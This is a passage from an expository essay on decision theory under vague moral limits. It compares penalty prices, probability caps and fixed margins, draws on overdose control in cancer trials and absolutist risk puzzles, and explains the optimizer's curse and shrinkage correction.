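More data do not remove the problem, because any finite set of observations contains few extreme events or none. Weitzman thinks the only legitimate way around it is strong prior knowledge that the damage is limited. He also asks whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and answers that they have to judge its relevance case by case. For example, he is less worried about genetically modified crops escaping into the wild, because natural selection has already tried countless mutations.

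### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus accepts that tail events can matter a great deal but thinks the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In his example, a building code sets how far houses must stand from an earthquake fault, and planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years gives a distance of 100 metres. The planners then repeat the analysis for earthquakes 10, 100 and 1,000 times rarer. If the distance hardly changes, the tail is irrelevant. If it changes but eventually settles, Nordhaus calls this *weak tail dominance*. Under *strong tail dominance*, the distance keeps growing, perhaps to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, and no best distance exists.

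Fat tails alone do not produce strong dominance. In Nordhaus's simplified version, an extra unit of consumption has infinite expected value only if η is at least 1 more than an exponent that measures how quickly probability falls as consumption gets lower. He estimated the exponent from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of his estimates were around 4, though the most extreme falls gave about 2.4. If the exponent is 3, η has to be at least 4, which he considers higher than the risk aversion people normally show. But national economic disasters since 1950 may be a poor guide to a planetary one.

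Nordhaus also argues that ancient ice cores put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would rule out strong dominance. Weitzman had considered such a limit in his earlier article. He argued that even if warming has a maximum, the damage at very high temperatures is so uncertain that it is effectively unlimited.

In March 2009, Weitzman answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He agreed that capping the loss or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity. But the finite number that remains is uncomfortably large and depends on obscure details of how the analyst made the cut. The Cauchy agent had the same problem when choosing whether to cut at 20, 40 or 60.

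Pindyck proposes a cap on the value of an extra unit of consumption and shows that it can reverse the effect of a fat tail. If η is 2 and this value stops rising at 6°C of warming, his formulas give an expected value of 11.2 with the thin tail and 9.0 with the fat one. If it stops rising at 15°C, they give 13.0 and 17.0. Pindyck is right that a fat tail need not justify more caution, but whether it does depends on the cap, which supports Weitzman's point about sensitivity.

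Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagree about how to combine estimates, which matters to an agent that consults several people. Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Nordhaus objects that independent studies should narrow the overall range. Weitzman replies that the studies are better treated as rival models, any of which could be right. Suppose ten people each give the agent a bell curve for the cutoff with a mean of 100 and a spread of 10. If their errors are independent, the combined spread is about 3.2, and with a penalty of 10,000 the agent stops at 88. If they are rival models, the spread stays at 10 and the agent stops at 65. People who share a language and a culture are unlikely to make independent errors about privacy, so the agent should stop closer to 65 than to 88.

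### How much carries over to the messages

The dismal theorem does not apply to the messages, because the penalty is fixed and the expected wrongness can never exceed K. The agent can also avoid it entirely by reading nothing, which gives up at most 120 units. A best stopping point therefore always exists, although it may be zero. In Nordhaus's terms, a finite penalty can produce weak tail dominance but not strong tail dominance.

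A penalty that grows with the overshoot comes closer to Weitzman's case. If the scale had no lower end, a Cauchy credence would make the expected overshoot infinite at every position, because the probability of a large overshoot shrinks too slowly to offset its size. But the cutoff is a number of messages and cannot be below zero, so the overshoot cannot exceed the number of messages the agent has read.

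Even on an endless scale, the agent could still choose a position, because the difference in expected wrongness between any two positions is finite. The stopping condition is still b = k × F(x). With a penalty of 5 per message of overshoot, the Cauchy agent would stop at 86.2. Nordhaus makes the general point that a policy choice can have a definite answer even when the outcome has no definite expected value, because the choice depends on how the options differ.

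Weitzman's warning about sensitivity applies here too. The agent is worse off than a climate scientist in one respect: the scientist can gradually learn about the spread from new data, but the agent never finds out when it has crossed the cutoff. Only its prior knowledge about clear cases can thin the tail. The agent is better off in another respect, because it has a limited amount at stake and can work out in advance how much it could lose by not knowing the tail.

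### Trying several tail shapes

Weitzman recommends that economists present honest sensitivity analyses with many assumptions about extremes. The agent can do this with the median and quartiles it already has. It fits two or three curves with different tails to the same quartiles, finds the stopping point for each, checks the ends of the range, and reports the lowest and highest answers.

For a median of 100 and quartiles of 93.3 and 106.7, the normal curve has a spread of 10, the Laplace curve has a spread of 13.8 and the Cauchy curve has a scale of 6.7. They give these stopping points:

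| Tail shape | K = 100 | K = 1,000 | K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83 | 73 | 65 |
| Laplace | 84 | 62 | 39 |
| Cauchy | 87 | 54 | 0 |

With a penalty of 100, the range is only 4 messages, and the agent doesn't need to spend more time on its tails. The range grows to 19 messages with a penalty of 1,000. With a penalty of 10,000, the quartiles hardly constrain the answer, and the agent has to consider directly how likely cutoffs at 60, 40 and 20 are.

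The agent could instead give each shape a weight and average the curves. This is the standard method if the agent has a definite view about the weights. But at high stakes, the fattest tail dominates the average. With a penalty of 10,000, the agent still reads nothing under an even mixture of the normal and Cauchy curves, but it reads 54 if the Cauchy curve gets only a tenth of the weight. Reporting a single figure would hide how much the result depends on a weight that the agent may have picked almost arbitrarily.

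The agent should also calculate how much it would lose from each error. Suppose the penalty is 10,000. If the normal curve is right, reading nothing gives up about 63 units. If the Cauchy curve is right, the expected wrongness of reading 65 messages exceeds the gain by over 300 units. An agent that finds both curves credible therefore has a reason to stop nearer the lower end of the range.

The penalty and the centre may change the answer as well as the tail. *Decision-making under model misspecification*, a study of climate policy, fixes one source of uncertainty at a time at its central estimate and compares the resulting recommendations. The agent can similarly change the tail, the penalty and the centre one at a time. If the penalty could be either 1,000 or 10,000, the stopping point is 73 or 65 messages under the normal curve and 54 or 0 under the Cauchy curve. The agent can then tell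 the colleague that the stopping point lies anywhere from 0 to 73, depending mainly on how seriously to take the possibility of a very early cutoff.

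## Choosing between a price, a probability cap and a fixed margin

Pricing the expected wrongness requires a penalty, and many principals cannot say confidently what it should be. Two other rules need no penalty. A *probability cap* forbids any act whose probability of crossing the cutoff exceeds a set figure, such as 5 per cent. A *knowledge rule* lets the agent act only where it knows the act is permitted.

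### The three rules on the standard case

Operations researchers call such a cap a *chance constraint*. The agent maximizes its gain B(x) subject to F(x) ≤ α, where α is the cap. Since reading more always increases the gain, the agent reads right up to the cap. In the standard case, a 5 per cent cap puts the limit at 83.6 messages, so the agent reads 83 whole messages, the same number as with a penalty of 100.

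The knowledge rule comes from Isaacs's *Duty and knowledge* (2014). According to Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, the rule is that an agent may take a morally risky option only if the agent knows that the option is not of a forbidden kind. By the margin-for-error principle, the agent can know this only if the act is some distance from the cutoff. Suppose that distance must be at least 20 messages. If the cutoff is 97, the agent can know that reading 77 messages is permitted but not that reading 78 is.

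An agent that followed this rule perfectly would never cross the cutoff, because nobody can know something false. But it can't work out that its knowledge ends at 77 unless it knows that the cutoff is 97, and it may think it knows things it merely believes. In practice, the most it can do is keep a fixed margin from its best estimate of the cutoff, stopping at 80 if that estimate is 100.

The table shows where the three rules stop the agent as it becomes less sure of the cutoff.

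| Spread | Price, with K = 100 | Cap of 5% | Margin of 20 | Chance of crossing at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.8 | 91.8 | 80 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 80 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 76.5 | 67.1 | 80 | 15.9% |
| 30 | 77.3 | 50.7 | 80 | 25.2% |
| 40 | 120 | 34.2 | 80 | 30.9% |

The price and the cap give nearly the same stopping point at a spread of 10, but only because of the numbers in this example. As the spread grows, a fixed price eventually lets the agent read everything, while the cap keeps moving the stopping point back in proportion to the spread. The fixed margin stays the same whatever the spread. The agent therefore gives up about 10 messages even when the cutoff is almost certainly near 100. When the agent has little idea where the cutoff is, the same margin leaves the colleague with a nearly 1 in 3 risk that the agent will cross it.

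The advantage of the margin is that the agent can apply it without probabilities. To apply the cap, the agent needs one point on its credence curve, the position where F(x) reaches α. To apply the price, it needs the penalty, the gain rate and the shape of the curve around the stopping point.

Neither the cap nor the margin depends on the value of the next message. Suppose the 84th message is worth 50 units because it would let the agent file a whole project correctly. With a penalty of 100, reading it adds about 1 unit to the expected wrongness, but it raises the chance of crossing the cutoff to 5.5 per cent, which exceeds the cap. A single cap also allows the same probability of poisoning someone as of invading their privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore considers a separate threshold for each kind of wrong, such as 0.1 per cent for killing an innocent person.

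Williams mentions a stricter idea, *moral safety*, which says it is wrong even to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to cause. One could extend this to vague cases by forbidding anything not definitely permitted. The agent would then have to stop at the last definitely permitted message, but it can't locate that message any better than it can locate the cutoff.

### When a cap is a price in another form

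If the penalty grows by k for each message of overshoot, the price and the cap are the same rule. One more message adds k to the penalty if the agent has already crossed the cutoff, so under the price the agent stops where b = k × F(x). This is the same as F(x) = b/k, where a cap of b/k would also stop it.

| Penalty per message of overshoot | Equivalent cap | Stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 91.6 |
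| 20 | 5% | 83.6 |
| 100 | 1% | 76.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 69.1 |

Being comfortable with a 1 per cent risk implies a penalty, even if the principal can't name one. It implies that reading one message too many does as much harm as sorting 100 messages does good. The principal can then ask whether that comparison seems right.

A penalty translates into a particular cap only at a given gain rate. If each message were worth 2 units, a penalty of 100 per message would correspond to a cap of 2 per cent, and the agent would continue to 79.5. A principal who insists on 1 per cent regardless of what the messages are worth is raising the penalty in proportion to the gain, which is hard to justify if the penalty measures harm to the colleague.

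The agent must also be able to stop anywhere. Suppose the messages come in folders of 70 and 20, and the agent must read each folder completely or not at all. A 5 per cent cap allows the larger folder but not both, since reading 90 messages has a 15.9 per cent chance of crossing the cutoff. With the equivalent price of 20 per message of overshoot, reading 90 is worth 73.3 and reading 70 is worth 69.9, so the agent should read both folders. The rules disagree because the cap depends only on the chance of a crossing, while the price also takes into account its size, which would probably be small.

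A fixed penalty has no equivalent probability cap, because the stopping point under a penalty depends on the probability density at that point, not on the total credence that the cutoff lies below it.

### Why the far tail drops out

A cap of 1 per cent stops the agent at the 1 per cent *quantile*, the position with 1 per cent of its credence below it. It doesn't matter how the agent spreads that 1 per cent over the lower positions. It doesn't matter under the growing penalty either, because once the agent has crossed the cutoff, another message adds k to the penalty whether the cutoff was at 75 or at 10.

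In the standard case, about 0.13 per cent of the agent's credence is on cutoffs below 70. If the agent moves all of this credence to a cutoff of exactly 10, it still stops at 76.7 under a penalty of 100 per message. Its expected wrongness there rises from 3.4 to 11.1 units, and most of that total now comes from the 0.13 per cent.

A probability cap is convenient for an agent that can't tell whether an early cutoff would be at 60 or at 20. But the agent still has to locate the quantile, and a strict cap puts the quantile in the tail. For a median of 100 and quartiles of 93.3 and 106.7, a 5 per cent cap stops the agent at 83.6 on a normal curve, 77.6 on a Laplace curve and 57.4 on a Cauchy curve. A 1 per cent cap stops it at 76.7 on the normal curve and 61.9 on the Laplace curve, and allows nothing at all on the Cauchy curve. At a 20 per cent cap, all three stopping points are between 90.7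 and 91.6, so the agent can ignore the shape of the tail only if the cap is fairly loose.

### Where the figure comes from

Critics usually object that probability caps are arbitrary. Tarsney asks why going to a football game should be perfectly all right if you are 27 per cent confident that it would break a promise, but strictly forbidden at 28 per cent. One answer is that the cap is equivalent to a growing penalty, so whatever justifies the penalty also justifies the cap. But a deontologist who rejects the multiplicative model cannot use that answer.

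Tarsney derives a cap without multiplying anything, by using *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another when it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. The heads ticket may turn out better, but it is hard to see a reason to choose it.

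In Tarsney's main example, you may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. Painting is worth 5 to you and the game is worth 20. Keeping a promise is worth more than any such pleasure, and breaking one is worse than losing any such pleasure. If the chance that you promised is exactly 50 per cent, both options have a 50 per cent chance of a result worth at least 20. Painting has no chance of a broken promise and some chance of a kept one, so it dominates. If the chance is 49 per cent, the game is more likely than painting to give a result worth at least 20, and neither option dominates. Tarsney therefore gets a cap of 50 per cent. Catholic moral theologians once defended a similar rule, called *probabiliorism*.

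This cap allows reading messages up to 100. With a fixed penalty of 100, the expected wrongness at that point is 50 units, which hardly any principal would accept. Tarsney grants that a judge who is 49 per cent sure that a defendant is innocent should not pass sentence. He regards 50 per cent as the least demanding cap a deontologist can adopt, and allows for stricter principles. The threshold is also lower in some cases. For example, if there is a one-in-three chance that your team will lose and the game will be worth −10, painting dominates from 40 per cent upwards.

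The best-known probability cap in law is the requirement to prove a defendant's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, considers a similar standard for killing and concludes that it "faces insurmountable obstacles". He thinks deontologists would do better to fit their theories into decision theory.

### Overdose control in cancer trials

Some cancer researchers use a probability cap whenever they choose a dose. An early trial of a new cancer drug looks for the *maximum tolerated dose*, at which a set proportion of patients, such as a third, would suffer severe side effects. Too high a dose harms the patient, while too low a dose fails to treat a serious illness effectively. Nobody knows the maximum tolerated dose in advance, so the researchers start with a credence distribution and revise it as patients respond.

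Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998) introduced *escalation with overdose control* in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*. The design caps at α the probability that the next patient's dose is above the tolerated one. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010) explain in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* that the first patient gets the lowest available dose. Each later patient gets the dose x at which F(x) = α, where F(x) is the researchers' current credence that the tolerated dose is below x.

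They also show that this is the dose with the smallest expected loss if the loss has a particular form. Let γ be the tolerated dose. The loss is:

- α × (γ − x) if the dose is too low
- (1 − α) × (x − γ) if the dose is too high

With a cap of α = 25 per cent, each milligram too much counts three times as heavily as each milligram too little. Raising the dose x slightly adds (1 − α) per milligram to the loss if x is already too high, and subtracts α per milligram if it is still too low. If F(x) is the probability that x is too high, the expected increase and decrease balance when (1 − α) × F(x) = α × (1 − F(x)), which simplifies to F(x) = α.

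The same formula applies to the messages. Each message read gains 1 unit, and each one read past the cutoff also incurs a penalty of 100. Leaving a permitted message unread therefore loses 1 unit, and reading a forbidden one loses a net 99, so the cap is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. A doctor who finds it easier to compare overdoses with underdoses than to choose a probability can set the cap this way.

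The cap limits the probability that a dose exceeds the tolerated one, not how many patients suffer side effects. If the trial's target is a third, a third of patients would suffer them even at the tolerated dose. Trials often start with a cap of 25 or 30 per cent and raise it gradually to 50 per cent, at which point overdoses and underdoses count equally. They start low because researchers know least at the beginning, when they are most likely to give a dose far above the tolerated one.

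Babb and his colleagues compared their design with seven others in simulations. Compared with a version of the *continual reassessment method*, a widely used Bayesian design, it overdosed a smaller share of patients, produced fewer severe side effects and estimated the tolerated dose about as accurately. Later simulations by Chu, Lin and Shih, which Tighiouart and Rogatko describe, also found fewer overdoses, but the fixed cap that protected patients made the design slower to settle on the right dose.

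In 1999, the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia used the design to test the drug R115777. The researchers began with their credence about the tolerated dose spread evenly from 60 to 600 mg/m², and they raised the cap from 30 to 50 per cent during the trial. After 33 patients, the median of their credence was 328 mg/m², and 95 per cent of it lay between 160.5 and 536.1 mg/m². That range is only about a quarter narrower than the 95 per cent interval they started with.

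Tighiouart and Rogatko point out that a probability cap protects patients only as well as the credence it is based on. In another trial, the target was severe side effects in 20 per cent of patients, and the cap started at 25 per cent. Six of the 39 patients (15.4 per cent) had severe side effects, which was below the target. But the rate was 36.4 per cent among the 11 patients with kidney cancer (four patients) and about 7 per cent among the other 28 (two patients). The trial's researchers had adjusted each dose for a substance in the patient's blood that might neutralize the drug, but not for the type of cancer, so they overdosed one group and underdosed the other.

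Trials have used overdose control since the late 1990s, and free software makes the calculation easy. Many researchers still prefer simpler designs that raise the dose in preset steps.

### Learning from crossings

In dose-finding, unlike with the messages, each patient provides evidence about where the tolerated dose lies, because side effects are visible and that dose is defined by how often they occur. Tighiouart and Rogatko prove that with a fixed cap, the next dose is never higher after a patient has severe side effects and never lower after a patient has none. Raising the cap immediately after a bad reaction can lead to a higher dose. To address this, *Toxicity-dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017) makes the cap depend on the side effects observed so far.

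An agent with the messages could learn in the same way if it had a similar signal. Suppose it reads 83 messages, with a 4.5 per cent chance of having crossed, and knows that the colleague complains 60 per cent of the time about an invasion and 20 per cent of the time about permitted reading. If the colleague complains, the chance that it crossed rises to:

(0.045 × 0.6) / (0.045 × 0.6 + 0.955 × 0.2) = 12 per cent

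With a 5 per cent cap, it should then read only 79 messages on the next job of the same kind. If the colleague doesn't complain, the chance falls to 2.3 per cent and it can read 85.

A perfect signal would help even more. Suppose the penalty is 100 per message of overshoot and an alarm sounds at the first forbidden message. The agent would stop at once, so its penalty could never exceed 100. It could keep reading until the chance that the next message sets off the alarm reached 1 per cent, which would let it read 83 messages instead of 76.

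But the agent has no alarm, and the figures of 60 and 20 per cent are invented. To estimate them, it would need a record of complaints about readings it already knew were or were not invasions, and no such record can exist near the cutoff. Without a signal that tracks the limit, approaching it gradually, as in the cancer trials, gives the agent no extra protection.

### Two acts that each pass the cap

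A probability cap also causes problems when several acts are considered together. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine two skiers on separate paths down a mountain. Each is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each skier only by shooting them dead. Your moral theory requires you to shoot someone who is doing this deliberately, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is doing it innocently. You can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

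Suppose each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, and the two chances are independent. Under a 5 per cent cap, you may shoot either skier, considered separately. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is 2p − p², where p is 0.04, which comes to 7.8 per cent, so it seems you may not shoot both.

This violates a principle that Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If you may do one thing whether or not you do another, and the other whether or not you do the first, you may do both. His example is criminal justice. If courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 4 per cent or less, each conviction can pass a 5 per cent cap. But after 100 independent convictions at 4 per cent, the chance that at least one prisoner is innocent is 98 per cent. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to knowingly punish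 the innocent seems unable to accept any system of punishment.

Huemer argues that an absolutist, who holds that no amount of good can justify a certain kind of act, has only two alternatives to a probability cap. One is to apply the prohibition at any probability above zero, which forbids almost everything, since almost anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten. The other is to apply it only at a probability of 1, in which case it almost never applies.

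A price avoids the conflict because expected values add up. If the penalty for killing an innocent person is K, shooting one skier has an expected penalty of 0.04 × K and saves 10 people, while shooting both has an expected penalty of 0.08 × K and saves 20. So if each shot is worth taking, both together are too. A cap derived from a price therefore applies to each act separately, and the derivation doesn't support applying the same 5 per cent cap to a whole series. But an absolutist can use a price only if the gains are capped.

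### Two acts under one cutoff

The skiers' innocence depends on two separate facts, one about each skier, but with vague limits a single fact often decides both cases. Suppose the agent sorts files for two colleagues whose messages are equally personal, and reads the same number from each. The same cutoff applies to both, so the agent wrongs either both colleagues or neither. The table compares the two situations when each act has a 4 per cent chance of crossing, which in the standard case means reading about 82.5 messages.

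| | Independent cutoffs | One shared cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No wrongs | 92.2% | 96% |
| Exactly one wrong | 7.7% | 0% |
| Two wrongs | 0.2% | 4% |
| At least one wrong | 7.8% | 4% |
| Expected number of wrongs | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With a shared cutoff, the chance of at least one wrong doesn't rise, so the pair stays within a 5 per cent cap and Jackson and Smith's problem disappears. If the agent reads different numbers from the two colleagues, the joint chance is that of the larger number.

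However, the expected number of wrongs still doubles, and the cap does not depend on that number. The agent could read 82 messages from each of 1,000 colleagues and stay within the cap, even though crossing the cutoff would wrong all of them. A price, unlike the cap, rises with the number of colleagues.

Real limits may share only part of their uncertainty. Doubt about what counts as an invasion of privacy affects both colleagues' cases, while doubt about how much one colleague minds affects only that colleague's case. The chance of crossing at least one limit then usually lies between 4 and 7.8 per cent.

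### Attempts to save the cap

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply to Jackson and Smith by asking whom the prohibition protects. If it rests on what each individual is entitled to object to, the cap should apply to each person's risk. You may then shoot both skiers, because each faces a 4 per cent chance of being wrongly killed, and the 7.8 per cent chance that at least one of them is wrongly killed is not a risk to either one alone.

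This works for the skiers, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackson and Smith, and also Huemer, reply that the problem returns when several risks fall on one person. Suppose the agent sorts a colleague's messages and also their photographs, with an independent 4 per cent chance of going too far in each. Doing both jobs exposes the colleague to a 7.8 per cent risk, which exceeds the cap, so the agent may do either job but not both. Huemer adds that a cap for each person favours spreading risk widely. It would permit a 4 per cent risk to each of 1,000 people, which wrongs 40 of them on average, but forbid a 6 per cent risk to one person.

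Tarsney responds by applying the cap to each choice separately, never to a combination. He defends this by pointing out that deontologists forbid telling one lie now even to avoid telling five later, so they already refuse to add up wrongs across choices. He argues that shooting both skiers with a single bullet still counts as two choices if you could have shot either one alone. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you face a single choice with a 7.8 per cent risk, which the cap forbids. Whether you may shoot both therefore depends on whether you could have shot only one, even if you were never going to, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

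An agent could also cap the total risk and share it out among its acts. To keep the chance of ever crossing a cutoff under 5 per cent when each job has its own independent cutoff, it could read 80 messages per job if it had two jobs, 74 if it had ten, or 67 if it had 100. If all the jobs shared one cutoff, it could read 83 per job, however many jobs it had. The drawback is that an act can become forbidden merely because of the agent's earlier acts. Tarsney finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, just because the other has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

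Tarsney thinks every absolutist faces a difficulty of this kind, and shows it with a sorites, a series of cases that each differ slightly from the last. In the first, someone runs a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If that is permissible, it seems permissible for 1,000 people each to do the same independently, although an innocent person will then almost certainly die. The next steps replace the 1,000 people with one person acting 1,000 times, then with one person pressing 1,000 buttons at once, and then with a single button and a single choice. Finally, the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and the agent learns their names. The absolutist accepts the first case and rejects the last, so has to reject one of the steps between them. Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step from many choices to one.

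The knowledge rule does not escape the problem, even though permissions based on knowledge combine. If the agent knows that its reading from one colleague is permitted, and knows the same about another, it can conclude that both are. Suppose it does 1,000 jobs with independent cutoffs and a 0.5 per cent chance of crossing in each. If it knows of every job that it stayed within the limit, it should be able to conclude that it never crossed any limit, yet the probability of that is only 0.7 per cent. So either the agent does not know that it stayed within the limit in some of the jobs, although each is 99.5 per cent likely to be permitted, or it knows something that is almost certainly false by its own credences. Under the first option, what the agent may do today depends on how many similar jobs it has done, as it does under the lifetime budget.

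## Correcting for the optimizer's curse

In the examples so far, the agent has known its position exactly, because the messages were all roughly equally personal and it only had to count them. Suppose instead that some are love letters and others are about lunch, and the agent can choose among many plans for sorting the files, each of which involves reading different messages. A plan's position is now the number of ordinary messages that would be equally intrusive to read. The agent has to estimate each plan's position and usefulness before starting. If it compares many plans and picks the one that looks best, that plan will usually be worse than it looks, even if the estimates have no systematic error.

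### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate the effect with three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average. But the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with 30.

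Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, so the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so its error averages zero, and the chosen option's error must average zero or more. That average is exactly zero only if the analyst is certain to pick the best option.

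The three options above are equally good, which makes the disappointment as large as possible. Smith and Winkler also tried true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but their simulation contained an error. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to*, the original article, published new figures:

| Gap Δ between the options | Chance of picking the best | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
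|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With a gap of 1, the analyst picks the best option nearly three times in four but is still disappointed by 0.54 on average, because the best option is more likely to be picked when its estimate is too high.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is a problem with the forecast, and that the choice need not be bad. When every estimate is equally noisy, the best-looking option is often still the most sensible pick. But the agent with the messages needs more than a ranking, because it must know how likely a plan is to cross the cutoff before it can apply a penalty or a probability cap.

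### A plan that only looks safe

Suppose the agent compares 100 plans that are all truly at 83.4, the best stopping point in the standard case. Its estimates of their positions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The table shows the average estimated position of the safest-looking plan as the number of plans grows.

| Plans compared | Safest-looking plan appears at | Estimated chance of crossing there | True chance |
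|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 79.1 | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 75.7 | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 70.8 | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 67.2 | 0.05% | 4.8% |

With 100 plans, the agent underestimates the chance of crossing by a factor of more than 20. If it only carries out the plan, the mistake does little harm, because all the plans were equally risky. The mistake does harm when the agent uses the apparent slack to read more. An agent that estimates it is at 70.8 will also estimate that it has room for another 12.5 ordinary messages. Reading them actually takes it to 95.9, where the chance of crossing is 34 per cent. The extra reading gains 12.5 units and adds about 29 to the expected wrongness.

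Adding the noise to the spread of the agent's credence about the cutoff still leaves the estimated chance of crossing far too low. The combined spread is √(10² + 5²), or 11.2, which raises the estimated chance of crossing at 70.8 from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. This calculation treats the plan's error as equally likely to be in either direction, but the agent picked this plan out of 100 for its low estimate, so the plan's true position is probably higher than the estimate.

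A probability cap is also vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. Suppose 50 plans are truly at 80 and worth 80 units each, while another 50 are at 90 and worth 90. The agent knows these gains but has to estimate the positions. Under a 5 per cent cap, it rejects any plan that appears to be above 83.6. A plan at 90 passes about one time in ten, when its estimate is low enough, so about five of the 50 get through. The agent then picks the most useful plan that passed, almost certainly one of those five. That plan has a 15.9 per cent chance of crossing the cutoff, even though the agent applied the 5 per cent cap to every plan.

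### Errors in the gain, the position and the cutoff

The agent can also be wrong about how useful a plan is. If 100 plans are each worth 83.4 units and the errors in estimating their gains have a standard deviation of 5, the best-looking plan appears to be worth 95.9. The agent may then accept up to 12.5 units more expected wrongness than the plan justifies.

Errors in the gain and the position differ from plan to plan, so an agent that picks the best-looking plan tends to pick one whose errors make it look better than it is. An error in the credence about the cutoff affects every plan in the same direction. If the agent centres its credence curve on 100 when its evidence supports 90, any plan that reaches 83.4 has a 25 per cent chance of crossing the cutoff, instead of the 4.8 per cent the agent calculates.

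Smith and Winkler show how shared errors change the effect of selection. They take two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one estimate is too high, so an analyst who picks the option with the higher estimate usually overestimates it. If the errors are always the same, that chance is 50 per cent and the chosen estimate is right on average.

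Selecting among plans therefore doesn't make a shared error worse, but comparing 1,000 plans instead of ten doesn't average it out either, because the extra plans give the agent no information about where the cutoff is. Selection can make the error worse if the agent also chooses among credences. With a penalty of 10,000, the normal, Laplace and Cauchy curves fitted to the same quartiles gave stopping points of 65, 39 and 0. An agent that tried all three and kept the one that allowed the most reading would also be selecting for error in its credence.

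### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst believed beforehand, and then to choose using the results. Suppose the true positions of plans follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ. The agent estimates one plan's position as v, with an error that has a standard deviation of σ. By Bayes' rule, its best estimate of the true position is:

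m + w × (v − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This pulls, or *shrinks*, the estimate towards the average plan. If the estimates are precise compared with the real differences between plans, w is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. If they are mostly noise, w is close to 0. The remaining error has a standard deviation of √w × σ.

Suppose the plans' true positions have a mean of 83.4 and a standard deviation of 5, and the estimation errors also have a standard deviation of 5. Then w is 0.5. The safest-looking of 100 plans appears at 65.6 on average, and the correction moves it halfway back to the mean, to 74.5. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 3.5 messages, which the agent adds to the spread of its credence about the cutoff. The chance of crossing is then 0.8 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent if the agent takes the original estimate at face value. In the earlier example,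 every plan's true position was 83.4, so τ and w are both zero and the correction returns every estimate to 83.4.

When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change the choice. Suppose one plan appears at 76 with an error of 2, and another at 72 with an error of 10. Using the same mean and standard deviation for plans in general, the corrected positions are 77.0 and 81.1, so the first plan is probably safer even though it looked more intrusive. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which the uncorrected choice is worse. One box holds exactly 50 gold coins. Nine others hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and one of those labels reads 60. Anyone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

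### Why a correct prior removes the bias

The agent's beliefs about the plans before it sees the estimates are its *prior*. If the prior is correct, the corrected estimates don't suffer from the curse, however many plans the agent compares. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out the reasoning:

1. The agent looks at all its estimates and works out the expected position of each plan, given everything it has seen.
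2. It picks a plan using only those same estimates.
3. The fact that it picked this plan therefore tells it nothing new, and the expected position stays the same.

Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning". An unbiased estimate is right on average for a plan whose true position is fixed. But when the agent chooses, it knows the estimate and not the true position, so it needs a corrected estimate, which is right on average across all plans with the same original estimate.

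If the agent knows m, τ and σ, and the errors are independent, the correction doesn't depend on the length of the list. An estimate of 70.8 needs the same correction whether it is the only estimate or the lowest of 100.

The correction also leads to better choices on average, since the agent picks the plan with the best expected value given its evidence. But all of this depends on the prior matching how the true positions vary. Suppose the agent assumes a τ of 5 when all the plans are at 83.4. It corrects 70.8 only to 77.1 and puts the chance of crossing at 1.5 per cent, less than a third of the true 4.8. The agent's figure also depends again on how many plans it compares, falling from 2.7 per cent with ten plans to 1.0 per cent with 1,000.

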